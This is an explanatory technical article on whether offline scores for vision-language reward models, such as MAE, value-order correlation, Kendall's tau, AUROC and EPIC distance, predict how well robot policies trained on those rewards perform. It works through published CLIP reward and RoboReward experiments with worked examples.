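# Do offline accuracy scores for vision-language rewards predict how well the trained policy performs?

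## Vision-language rewards and the scores used to judge them

A vision-language reward is a score that a model computes for an agent's behaviour, usually a robot's, from images or video and a written instruction. For example, the model might score a video of a robot attempting to "open the middle drawer". A training algorithm then changes the robot's behaviour so that it earns high scores more often. Older methods get the score from people who label every attempt or from formulas that engineers write and tune for each task. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) describe the lack of accurate rewards as a severe limit on training real robots by trial and error.

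Many of these models now exist; Lee and colleagues alone compared 22. Developers usually compare them by offline scores, which anyone can compute on recorded attempts without training a robot. Only an experiment can show whether the reward with the better offline score also produces the better robot policy.

### Policies, rollouts and rewards

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an agent's actions from its current sensor readings. A rollout is one recorded attempt at a task by a policy, from the first camera frame to the last. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. The policy produces rollouts, a reward function assigns numbers to them, and the algorithm makes the actions that led to high numbers more likely. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy.

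Lee and colleagues state the goal in the standard way, as finding the policy π with the largest expected sum of rewards:

V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over rollouts produced by π, so the rollouts being averaged change as training goes on. Rewards can be given at every step or, if they are episodic, as a single number at the end of each rollout.

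The formula has no term for the drawer itself, so what a high V means depends on the reward r. If r is a ground-truth reward, taken from simulator state or a human judge, a high V means that the robot does the task. If r comes from a learned model, a high V means this only to the extent that the model correctly scores the rollouts the policy learns to produce. Most experiments in this field start from a base policy, which is the policy before it trains on the reward under test. It has often learned to imitate human demonstrations and succeeds some of the time.

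### Three forms of vision-language reward

Image-text similarity is the oldest of the common forms. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures, converts an image and a sentence into two lists of numbers, x and y, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them, x·y / (|x||y|). A frame that matches the sentence gets a high reward. This method needs no robot data. In the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) regard such a score as a rough semantic prior that often needs rescaling or a threshold before it can work as a reward.

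A progress reward estimates how much of the task the robot has done, on a scale from 0 to 1 or on a short rubric. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to output such a number for every frame. The training target for frame t of a successful demonstration with T frames is t/T, so frame 30 of 120 counts as a quarter done. This assumption is convenient but rough, since a robot may spend half its time lining up a grasp. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) skips the training and asks a general-purpose model for completion percentages. It shuffles the frames first, because when the frames are in order the model tends to give steadily rising percentages whatever the video shows.

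A success detector outputs only whether the robot completed the task, usually as a probability. *TOPReward*, by Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), prompts a model with the statement that the video shows a robot completing the instruction, and uses the logarithm of the probability that the next word is "True" as the reward. The same number also works as a progress estimate when computed on longer and longer openings of the video, so success detectors and progress estimators are not sharply distinct.

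Turning a probability into a verdict of success or failure requires a threshold, and changing the threshold in effect turns the same model into a different success detector. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026), a paper on training policies that map images and instructions to robot actions, counts a Robometer probability above 0.85 as success. Robometer's published training recipe ends an attempt at 0.6, according to *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

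### Two ways to judge a reward

The cheap way is to collect rollouts with known outcomes, run the reward model over them, and measure how well its numbers agree with the truth. This gives the offline score. (Offline reinforcement learning is something else: it trains a policy, using recorded rollouts only.)

One way to judge a reward is to train a policy on it and count how often the policy succeeds, using a judge independent of that reward. Ma and colleagues do not use this as their main measure because it becomes very resource-intensive for a reward meant to cover hundreds of tasks and many robots. Zhang and colleagues point out that the result also depends on exploration, the policy's architecture and how the scene resets between attempts, so a policy can improve even if the reward does not measure progress faithfully. They also note that a well-calibrated estimator can be too sparse,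 noisy or slow to train a policy.

### The standard offline scores

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the predicted score r̂ᵢ and the true score rᵢ over N rollouts:

MAE = (1/N) Σ |r̂ᵢ − rᵢ|

A lower MAE is better. Lee and colleagues use it with a rubric from 1 to 5, where an MAE below 1 means that predictions are off by less than one level on average. MAE doesn't reflect the direction of an error, so scoring a failure two levels too high raises it as much as scoring a success two levels too low, even though the first error rewards the robot for failing. Harmless differences in scale also raise MAE. A reward that is always half the true one can have a large MAE, even though it has the same best policy.

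Correlation with the ground-truth reward removes the problem of scale. Pearson's r divides the covariance of the two sets of scores by the product of their standard deviations:

r = Σ(r̂ᵢ − m̂)(rᵢ − m) / √[Σ(r̂ᵢ − m̂)² · Σ(rᵢ − m)²]

with m̂ and m the two means. It runs from −1 to 1, and it does not change if someone adds a constant to every prediction or multiplies them all by a positive one. The price is that absolute levels drop out, and these matter as soon as a threshold turns the score into a verdict. (A relative of this measure, EPIC distance, compares whole reward functions after removing differences that cannot change which policy is best.)

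Value-order correlation (VOC) works inside a single video. Ma and colleagues introduced it as the rank correlation between the predicted values of the frames and their order in time. If no two values tie, the usual formula is

VOC = 1 − 6 Σdₖ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of frames and dₖ is the gap between a frame's place in time and its place when the frames stand in order of predicted value. Take five frames with predicted values 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. Only the second and third are out of order, Σdₖ² is 2, and VOC is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

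Researchers normally compute VOC only on successful videos, because only in those are later frames reliably closer to completion. The score therefore doesn't measure how the reward treats failures. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RoboValue*, observe that a model whose output simply rises over time can earn a high VOC without responding to the scene, so they add a variant that also plays the frames backwards. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also has a reversed variant, for testing models that judge progress by comparing pairs of frames. Chen and colleagues add that VOC cannot show whether the reward depends on the instruction, because the same rising curve would fit any instruction. Ma and colleagues concede that VOC is poorly suited to tasks such as stirring or wiping, which have no unique order of frames. The definition of VOC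 also varies. Liang and colleagues report a "VOC" that is a Pearson correlation with time, so VOC scores from different papers may not be comparable.

Kendall's tau, as Liang and colleagues use it, compares whole rollouts. They take failed, suboptimal and successful attempts at one task and check whether the final rewards put them in the right order. Their reason is that a useful reward has to be low for bad attempts as well as high for good ones. For n rollouts, count the pairs that the reward orders correctly (C) and the pairs that it orders wrongly (D):

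τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

This version is tau-a. Tied pairs count as neither agreement nor disagreement but stay in the denominator, so even a perfect reward scores slightly below 1 if two rollouts are equally good. Tau-b corrects for ties. Both versions give every pair the same weight, whether it compares a success with a near miss or with a complete failure, and both ignore the size of the gap between the two rewards. Chen and colleagues report tau-b for progress within successful episodes, so their score resembles VOC and does not test the reward on failures.

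AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random success scores above a random failure. Pair every success with every failure and count:

AUROC = (pairs with the success higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all such pairs

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Liu and colleagues use nearly the same measure, which they call success accuracy, but give no credit for ties. AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing models whose outputs are on different scales. But it pools all failures, so good performance on easy ones can hide poor performance on hard ones. On one drawer-opening task, Luo and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.850 for Robometer against all failures. Against wrong-object failures, in which the robot opened a drawer that the instruction did not name, the AUROC was 0.539, barely better than guessing.

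Precision and recall apply once there is a verdict. A true positive (TP) is a success that the detector accepts, a false positive (FP) is a failure that it accepts, and a false negative (FN) is a success that it rejects:

precision = TP / (TP + FP), recall = TP / (TP + FN)

*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* gives the usual argument for tracking both precision and recall. High precision keeps false positives from pushing the policy the wrong way, and enough recall leaves a signal to learn from. Both depend on the threshold, but precision also depends on how often the policy succeeds. Suppose a detector accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures. If half the rollouts succeed, its precision is 0.90. If a weak base policy succeeds in only one rollout in ten, the same detector's precision is 0.50, so half of the rollouts it rewards are failures.

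### Six rollouts scored by hand

An invented example shows how far these scores can disagree. Two reward models, A and B, score the same six rollouts of the instruction "put the red cup on the tray". A human judge rates each rollout's true progress from 0 to 1, and only 1.0 counts as success. For both models, a score of 0.75 or above counts as a prediction of success.

| Rollout | What happens | True | Reward A | Reward B |
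|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red cup on tray | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 2 | red cup on tray | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | drops the red cup at the tray's edge | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 4 | lifts the red cup, drops it at once | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | touches the red cup, never grips it | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 6 | puts the blue cup on the tray | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

By MAE, A is the better reward. Its errors are 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 1.0, which average 1.2/6 = 0.20. The errors of B are 0, 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, which average 1.8/6 = 0.30.

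Kendall's tau compares the rollouts in pairs, of which there are 15. Rollouts 1 and 2 are tied in the ground truth, so that pair counts as neither right nor wrong. B orders the other 14 pairs correctly, so its tau is 14/15 = 0.93. A ranks rollout 6, the worst, above the other five, which makes 5 pairs wrong and 9 right, so its tau is (9 − 5)/15 = 0.27.

Two successes and four failures make 8 success-failure pairs for AUROC. B scores the success higher in all 8, so its AUROC is 1.0. A scores rollout 6, a failure, above both successes, so its AUROC is 6/8 = 0.75.

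A accepts rollouts 1, 2 and 6, two of which are real successes, so its precision is 2/3 = 0.67. B accepts rollouts 1 to 4, two of which are real successes, so its precision is 2/4 = 0.50. Recall is 1.0 for both.

| Score | Reward A | Reward B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.30 | A |
| Kendall's tau | 0.27 | 0.93 | B |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 1.0 | B |
| Precision at 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 | A |

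Two of the scores favour A and two favour B, but B's weakness is easier to fix. Moving the threshold to 0.95 raises B's precision to 1.0 without changing the model. No threshold can do this for A, because A gives the blue cup its highest score. At 0.95, A accepts only that rollout, so its precision is zero. Adding sixteen more clumsy failures like rollout 5, all with low scores, would raise A's AUROC from 0.75 to 0.95, even though the blue cup would still outrank every real success.

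B looks like the safer reward to train on, though that depends on how it is used. Its continuous score is always higher for a better attempt, although a success scores only 0.1 more than a cup dropped at the tray's edge. If a threshold of 0.75 turns the score into a verdict, both attempts get the same reward.

Published results contain milder cases of the same thing. Chen and colleagues ran their method with a smaller and a larger version of the same model on 33 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of robot recordings. The larger version had the better VOC (0.890 against 0.874) but the worse MAE (0.191 against 0.163), so which version ranks higher depends on the score used.

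### What "predict" can mean

The claim that an offline score predicts policy performance has at least three meanings, and they call for different evidence.

Predicting policy performance can mean ranking reward models correctly, so that the reward with the best offline score trains the best policy. Lee and colleagues make a claim close to this when they call accuracy on held-out data an effective signal of later performance. Testing it requires training a policy with each of several rewards under the same conditions. Comparing only two or three rewards provides little evidence, because a random ranking would be correct half the time with two and one time in six with three.

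Predicting performance can also mean forecasting the size of the gain, which is harder. Ma and colleagues wrote that VOC has strong predictive power for policy learning, and their evidence includes seven real-world two-armed tasks. On each, they compared plain imitation of human demonstrations with a version that gave more weight to the steps where predicted progress rose. The reward model stayed the same and the tasks varied. On the two tasks with a VOC below 0.2, weighting reduced successes out of ten from 6 to 4 and from 7 to 4.67. On four of the other five, it added between 1 and 2.5 successes. But folding a dress had the second-highest VOC, 0.66, and gained nothing, while handing over a pen gained 1.5 with a VOC of 0.43. With ten trials per task, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The data fit the idea that a very low VOC is a bad sign much better than the idea that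 VOC measures how much a policy will gain.

The remaining, weaker sense of prediction is warning of a harmful reward before anyone trains on it. Harm can be a fall in true success, or a particular bad behaviour that grows while success rises. Luo and colleagues try to detect the second kind. They score the base policy's own rollouts and raise a flag if wrong-object failures earn more than the rollouts they compete with. Such a check can be useful even if it cannot show which of two acceptable rewards is better.

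A score can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, suppose a base policy succeeds 40% of the time, and training it with three different rewards lowers that to 35%, 30% and 25%. An offline score could rank the three rewards perfectly, but a developer who used it to choose the best one would still end up with a worse policy than the base policy.

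## CLIP rewards in 2023: the first paired tests

In 2023, two research teams computed offline scores for CLIP rewards using models of different sizes, and trained policies on the same rewards. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, taught a simulated humanoid robot to hold poses such as kneeling. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, trained agents to handle objects in a simulated house and to open apps on an emulated phone.

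### A humanoid trained from one sentence

Rocamonde and colleagues used an unmodified CLIP model. The reward at each step was the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the camera image and of a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

Much of what CLIP encodes about such an image, like the colour of the floor, has nothing to do with the pose. To filter some of this out, the team tried adding a baseline sentence, "a humanoid robot", which describes the scene without the goal. Let g, b and s be the vectors for the goal sentence, the baseline sentence and the image, all scaled to length 1, and let p be the point nearest to s on the line through b and g. The goal-baseline reward is

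R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖αp + (1 − α)s − g‖²

With α = 0, the reward is the plain cosine, because ‖s − g‖² = 2 − 2 s·g for vectors of length 1. With α = 1, it depends only on the image's position along the line between the two sentences. Most values in between gave a better reward than either extreme, but the main humanoid results use α = 0.

The team tried eight poses. For each, they took the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward from four training runs, and one author rated 100 of its rollouts. A rollout was a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of the steps. The success rate was 100% for kneeling, standing up, raising the arms, doing the splits and sitting in the lotus position, 64% for hands on hips, and 0% for crossed arms and standing on one leg.

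Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP could not tell crossed arms or hands on hips from ordinary standing. Standing on one leg may instead have failed because the simulated feet are round, which may make the pose physically impossible. If so, even a perfect reward would have produced 0%.

Rating rollouts by hand is slow, and the simulator has a ready-made reward for only one of the eight poses, standing up. To compare many versions of the reward, the team therefore also used an offline score called EPIC distance, which depends on an older idea called potential shaping.

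### Potential shaping

Engineers often add bonuses to a reward to guide an agent towards a distant goal. A badly chosen bonus can change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that one kind of bonus never does. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step from s to the next state s′:

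R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a robot has to fetch a cup and put it on a tray. It moves from the start to the cup and then to the tray, where the attempt ends. The true reward is 1 for reaching the tray and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. The potential is minus the number of moves left, so it is −2 at the start, −1 at the cup and 0 at the tray.

Moving from the start to the cup then earns a bonus of 0.9 × (−1) − (−2) = 1.1. Moving on to the tray earns 0.9 × 0 − (−1) = 1. Going back from the cup to the start earns 0.9 × (−2) − (−1) = −0.8, which is a penalty.

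| Route | True return | Return with bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| start, cup, tray | 0.900 | 2.900 |
| start, cup, start, cup, tray | 0.729 | 2.729 |

The bonuses raise both returns by exactly 2, so the direct route's return is still higher by the same amount. Over a whole attempt, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, leaving only −Φ(start), which the robot cannot influence.

With a simpler bonus of 1 for every move to the cup and no penalty for going back, the robot would earn more by never reaching the tray. The direct route would earn 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, while shuttling between the start and the cup forever would earn 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …, or about 5.26. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of shaped rewards to bonuses that do not come from a potential. They also showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, only bonuses that come from a potential are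 sure to be safe.

Harmless shaping can make a reward score badly offline. On the direct route, the shaped reward differs from the true one by 1.1 on the first step and 1 on the second. Its mean absolute error (MAE) is therefore 1.05, more than the full reward for success, although both rewards have the same best policy.

### EPIC distance

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to ignore differences of this kind. The calculation begins by replacing each reward R with a standardised version:

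C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) − L(s) + γL(s′) − γL̄

Here L(s) is the average reward for leaving s when the action and the next state are both drawn at random, and L̄ is the average of L over random states. Raising the potential of s lowers the reward for the step that leaves s. But it lowers the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, and the formula subtracts that average, so the change disappears. The other terms do the same for s′ and for constant shifts. EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards, over some chosen collection of steps, and turns it into a distance:

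D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Two rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling have a distance of 0. Uncorrelated rewards have a distance of 0.71, and exactly opposed ones have a distance of 1.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether this distance predicts training results in PointMaze, a simulation where a point must get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned four rewards from simulated feedback and wrote a fifth, called Mirage, to make the distance misleading. They trained policies on each reward with nine random seeds. The rewards are not vision-language models, but the experiment shows how the distance behaves. Policies trained on the true reward had a return of −5.19.

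| Reward | Distance, random rollouts | Distance, mixed rollouts | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. A point that moves at random rarely gets there. Mirage therefore has the smallest distance of the five on random rollouts, yet a policy trained on it does almost as badly as the worst. The mixed rollouts, which combine random and expert behaviour, visit the spot more often, and the distance measured on them separates the two useful rewards from the three bad ones.

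The adversarial method learns a reward and a policy together, and the policies it produced along the way did well, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05. Only new policies, trained from scratch on the finished rewards, failed. So the rewards were adequate for the steps that one policy took and misleading for the steps that another tried. (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, also criticise EPIC on theoretical grounds: under their definition, it bounds the worst-case loss from optimising the wrong reward neither from above nor from below.)

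### Four sizes of CLIP, one pose

In the humanoid experiments, removing the shaping made no difference. The CLIP reward and the human label both depend only on the state the robot has reached, so Rocamonde and colleagues show that the standardising step just subtracts a constant, which correlation ignores anyway. Their EPIC distance is an ordinary correlation with a yes-or-no label, written as a distance. If p is the share of images that show the goal pose, m₁ and m₀ are the mean CLIP rewards of goal images and other images, and σ is the standard deviation of all the rewards, then

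ρ = √(p(1 − p)) · (m₁ − m₀)/σ

The correlation rises and the distance falls as the two means move apart. The distance depends only on averages and overall spread, so it can't be used to tell whether some wrong pose gets a higher reward than every correct one, as the remote spot does in Mirage.

The team compared four CLIP models on kneeling only. From smallest to largest, they were RN50, ViT-L-14, ViT-H-14 and ViT-bigG-14, then the largest public CLIP model. The distance fell steadily with model size, almost linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. On the published plot it falls from roughly 0.6 to roughly 0.4, which means the correlation rises from about 0.28 to about 0.68.

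Rocamonde and colleagues report 0% success for each of the three smaller models and 100% for the largest, using two training runs per model. The raw ratings, which sort rollouts by how long the robot knelt, show the same stark difference between the two largest models. This suggests that the pass mark of half the steps did not alone turn a gradual improvement into a jump. The team concede that it is hard to predict from the distance when a policy will start to learn.

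The same distance from the true reward can also lead to different results on different tasks, so a developer could not have predicted from the distance alone whether a policy would succeed. In PointMaze, policies trained with rewards about 0.4 from the truth failed, while a humanoid trained with a CLIP reward at roughly that distance learned to kneel every time.

Rocamonde and colleagues took the test images from rollouts of every policy saved during the training run that earned the highest CLIP reward from the largest model. They could therefore compute this distance only after the largest model had trained a policy, so it was not a forecast in the ordinary sense. The images also show only what the robot did while learning from the best of the four rewards. If a smaller CLIP model gave high rewards to some wrong pose, and its own policy settled into that pose, the test set might contain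 few or no examples of it. The smaller models could then look better offline than they were in training.

### Precision, recall and returns at DeepMind

Baumli and colleagues asked directly whether offline scores can predict how well an agent performs. They turned CLIP into a success detector. For each image, CLIP computes its similarity to the goal sentence and to a set of other sentences, such as "lift the pink boat" when the goal is something else. A softmax turns these similarities into probabilities that add up to 1:

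p(goal) = exp(sim(goal)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(sentence)/τ)

The temperature τ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. If p(goal) exceeds a threshold β, the agent gets a reward of 1 and the attempt ends. Otherwise it gets 0 and carries on until time runs out.

The policies started from random weights and trained without the ground-truth reward. In Playhouse, the simulated house, they had to find an object, lift it or put it next to another one. On the emulated Android phone, they had to open one of ten common apps or, in a harder version, one from a larger set that included fifty less familiar apps.

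Baumli and colleagues compared model sizes in Playhouse using four CLIP models, two with NFNet image encoders (0.2 and 0.8 billion parameters) and two with Swin (0.8 and 1.4 billion). They ran each model on the same recorded rollouts and varied β to trace a precision-recall curve. Then they trained an agent on each reward for up to 150 million frames and measured its ground-truth return on goals not used in training. Larger models had better precision-recall curves, and the agents trained on them earned higher true returns. The paper plots both results but doesn't tabulate the values.

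The offline precision and recall are surprisingly low for rewards that work. The plot only extends to a precision of 0.30 and a recall of 0.25, so at least two-thirds of the successes the models reported in the recordings were false. By contrast, the scale for the true returns goes up to 0.8.

A policy can still learn from a low-precision detector if successes are rare in the recordings. Suppose 2% of images show a completed task, and the detector accepts 20% of those and 1% of the rest. Its precision is 0.004/(0.004 + 0.0098) = 0.29, but an image of a completed task is twenty times as likely to earn the reward as any other, so training favors completing the task as long as the false positives are scattered. If they were concentrated in one situation that the policy could easily reach, it could learn to seek out that situation instead, even though the detector's precision was the same.

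In the main experiments, true reward rose along with the CLIP reward during training in both the house and phone tasks. A systematic gap remained, which Baumli and colleagues attribute to errors in the CLIP reward. Part of the gap may instead arise because their plots take the CLIP return from training and the true return from held-out goals, which may be harder for the agent.

The team saw no reward hacking within their training budget. They use the term to mean overoptimization, in which the true reward falls while the learned one keeps rising. This is useful evidence that an imperfect reward can work in real training, but with longer training the policy might still have found errors to exploit. The reward's design may also have helped. An attempt ends with its first reward, so a policy can collect a false positive only once per attempt. With the humanoid reward, by contrast, a policy would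 collect reward at every step for a wrong pose that scores highly.

### What else changes with model size

In both studies the reward with the better offline score trained the better policy, but neither provides much evidence that the score predicts policy performance. Three of the four humanoid rewards tied at 0%, so an offline score unrelated to training would still have ranked the one successful model first a quarter of the time. The Playhouse comparison is stronger because the returns differ more gradually, but it also has only four models.

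Comparing models of different sizes is also a problem. A larger CLIP model may separate success from failure better on average, but it may also give a smoother reward from frame to frame, or give very high scores to fewer odd images. Any of these could improve the policy, and the offline score measures only some of them. In the humanoid study, the smallest model also has a different architecture and different training data from the other three. In both studies, someone who ignored the offline scores and chose the model with the most parameters would have made the same choice as someone who used them. Later rewards trained on robot data allow a better test, and Lee and colleagues have since linked lower scoring error in these rewards to higher policy success.

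Baumli's two models with 0.8 billion parameters differ in design, so comparing them could have helped to separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of size. The paper does not discuss them as a pair, and a single pair would provide little evidence.

Other experiments in the two papers changed the reward while keeping the CLIP model the same. Rocamonde and colleagues plotted the CLIP reward at each position of the car in MountainCar, a standard task in which a car must climb a hill. With the original plain graphics, the reward peaked in roughly the right place but was uneven on the way there, and training failed. With realistic textures and the goal-baseline reward, the plot looked much more like the slope of the hill, and policies trained with these textures succeeded every time for most values of α. This is a paired test with model size held constant, though the offline half is a judgement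 about the shape of a curve. On the humanoid, realistic textures raised kneeling success from 36% to 91%, and moving the camera raised it to 100%, but the team report no EPIC distances for these versions.

Their experiments with α come closer to testing whether offline scores predict policy performance. On kneeling, values above 0 improved the EPIC distance, but the policy trained with the largest model already succeeded every time at α = 0, so it could not improve. On the three poses with success rates below 100%, an α of 0.2 made little difference to success and larger values reduced it. The team did not report EPIC distances for those poses.

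Baumli and colleagues also compared different wordings of the goal in the phone tasks, changing nothing else. Descriptions of the finished state, such as "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android", led to better agents than commands such as "Open [TASK]". Precision-recall curves for each wording would have shown whether the offline score predicts agent performance when model size is fixed, but the paper reports only the returns for this comparison.

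## RoboReward: lower scoring error, higher robot success

Lee and colleagues made the strongest published case that offline accuracy predicts policy success. Their RoboReward, released in January 2026, consists of a dataset of scored robot videos, a benchmark and two reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They compared scoring error with policy success once in simulation and once on a real robot. In simulation, all the rewards came from checkpoints of one model, so model size could not explain the result, unlike in the CLIP studies.

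### Progress rewards and success rewards

Before building the dataset, the team tested three kinds of reward score to decide which to use. The tests used Robomimic, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The tasks were Lift (pick up a cube), Can (move a can to a bin) and Square (fit a square nut over a peg). A binary reward was 1 for success and 0 for anything else. A continuous progress reward was a number from 0 to 1, based on the simulator's measure of progress. A discrete progress reward sorted the same measure into five levels, scored 1 to 5. For each kind, the team trained Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model from Alibaba, to predict the simulator's label from a video of the whole attempt.

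The RoboReward paper then used each learned reward to improve a base diffusion policy trained on demonstrations. This kind of policy starts from random noise and refines it into an action over several steps. The training method, DSRL, learns which starting noise leads to high-reward actions, without changing the policy's weights.

Averaged over three runs, policies trained with either progress reward performed nearly as well as those trained with the simulator's ground-truth reward, while those trained with the learned binary reward did much worse. Lee and colleagues chose the five-level progress reward for their dataset because people can label it more consistently than a continuous scale.

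The ground-truth reward in this comparison was also binary, so a yes-or-no reward carried enough information to learn these tasks. The learned binary reward presumably failed because of its errors. An error in a binary reward gives a failure full reward or a success none, whereas a progress model that is off by one level still gives a near miss more than a complete failure.

The team had to train policies to find out which kind of reward was better, because MAE can't be compared directly across scales. An average error of 0.2 is a fifth of the range on a scale from 0 to 1, but a twentieth of the range on a scale from 1 to 5.

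Zhang and colleagues favor progress rewards, arguing that a success signal at the end cannot show whether the robot is advancing the task or undoing earlier work. Their argument concerns rewards given during an attempt, whereas those in the Robomimic study came only at the end. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a progress reward and a binary reward from the same vision-language model and gave each during the attempt. The progress reward produced better policies in ManiSkill3, another robot simulator. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) proposes a third kind of reward, the probability that the attempt will succeed given what has happened so far. This probability can fall and rise as the robot drifts away from success and recovers, which often happens during training.

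### A correlation of 0.83

For the main simulation result, Lee and colleagues compared several training checkpoints of the five-level reward model with the original Qwen2.5-VL. They measured each version's MAE on Robomimic rollouts held out of the reward model's training data, then ran reinforcement learning to convergence with each version on all three tasks.

RoboReward plots policy performance against accuracy, defined as the largest possible MAE minus the model's MAE. The correlation was 0.83, so a straight line accounts for about 69% of the variation in performance. RoboReward bases its claim that accuracy on held-out data is an effective signal of later performance on this result. The end of the paper goes further and calls benchmark progress "a meaningful proxy for real-world usefulness".

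How firm the figure of 0.83 is depends on the number of points behind it, which the paper's text does not give. Three tasks and a handful of checkpoints suggest a multiple of three. The usual 95% interval for a correlation r from n points comes from transforming r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

adding and subtracting 1.96/√(n − 3), and transforming back. For r = 0.83, z is 1.19.

| Points | 95% interval for r |
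|---|---|
| 9 | 0.37 to 0.96 |
| 12 | 0.49 to 0.95 |
| 15 | 0.55 to 0.94 |

The relationship is likely positive in every case, but it could be fairly weak. The intervals are probably also too narrow, because they are computed as if the points were independent, when several share a checkpoint or a task.

The range of models matters as much as the number of points. The original Qwen2.5-VL had no training on Robomimic scores, so it probably differed greatly from the finished model in both scoring error and robot success, and a few such points can produce a high correlation by themselves. Suppose an untrained model has an MAE of 1.6 and trains a policy to 10% success. Four later checkpoints have MAEs of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and their policies reach 85%, 90%, 80% and 85%. The correlation between accuracy and success is 0.96 over all five models and −0.32 over the four trained ones. The second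 correlation is the relevant one for a developer choosing between good rewards.

Part of the correlation could also reflect task difficulty, if the team measured MAE separately for each task. Lift is easier than Square for a policy to learn, and it may be easier for a model to score.

The setting favoured the offline score in other ways. The reward models had trained on the same tasks that the policies then learned, so the experiment does not show whether error on one set of tasks predicts success on another. DSRL can also choose only among actions that the base policy can generate, which probably kept the policies close to familiar behaviour, where the measured error still applied. A method that changes the policy more freely has more chances to produce attempts that the reward model scores wrongly.

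### Building a benchmark from successful videos

The simulation gave the team a reason to use MAE as the main score in RoboRewardBench, which has 2,831 recorded attempts by 14 types of robot. For each attempt, a model receives the video and the instruction and gives a score from 1 (no change relevant to the goal) to 5 (every requirement met). A 4 means the robot missed one minor requirement.

Most of the videos come from Open X-Embodiment, whose recordings are nearly all successful demonstrations, so Lee and colleagues used them to make examples of failure and partial progress. First, they kept the video and changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a success for that instruction, partial progress for putting the pepper on a shelf, and a failure for cleaning the pot. This should train a reward model to base its score on the instruction, although in later tests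 RoboReward still gave high scores to some attempts on the wrong object. Second, they cut successful videos short so that they end with the task partly done.

Another 1,000 attempts come from RoboArena, a project in which people run robot policies in many scenes and rate the results. These attempts include real policy failures.

The team trained the 8-billion-parameter RoboReward model from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL on 45,072 examples made in the same way. It had the lowest error of the 22 models tested, seven of which are shown in the table. Bridge is the part of the benchmark recorded on the WidowX, the arm the team later used for their real-robot test.

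| Model | Overall MAE | RoboArena | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 | 0.770 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 | 0.530 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 | 0.790 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 | 0.910 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 | 0.750 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 | 0.980 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 | 1.000 |

For scale, if the five labels were equally common, a model that answered 3 every time would have an MAE of 1.2.

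The overall figure averages 23 subsets with equal weight. RoboArena supplies more than a third of the attempts but counts for only one twenty-third of the score, the same as a subset with 19 videos. RoboReward 8B's MAE also varies widely, from 0.100 on one subset to 1.394 on another. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind built for robotics, has a lower error on 5 of the 23. On Austin VIOLA, a set of household tasks, Gemini's error is 0.300 and RoboReward's is 1.200.

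The labels may favour GPT-5 mini and RoboReward 8B. GPT-5 mini described the videos, planned the alternative instructions and checked the resulting scores. A person then reviewed every test example, but could see GPT-5 mini's reasoning while doing so. GPT-5 mini ranks second overall, ahead of the larger GPT-5, but only fifth on RoboArena, where people gave the original ratings. RoboReward 8B was trained on labels made by the same process, though it also leads on RoboArena.

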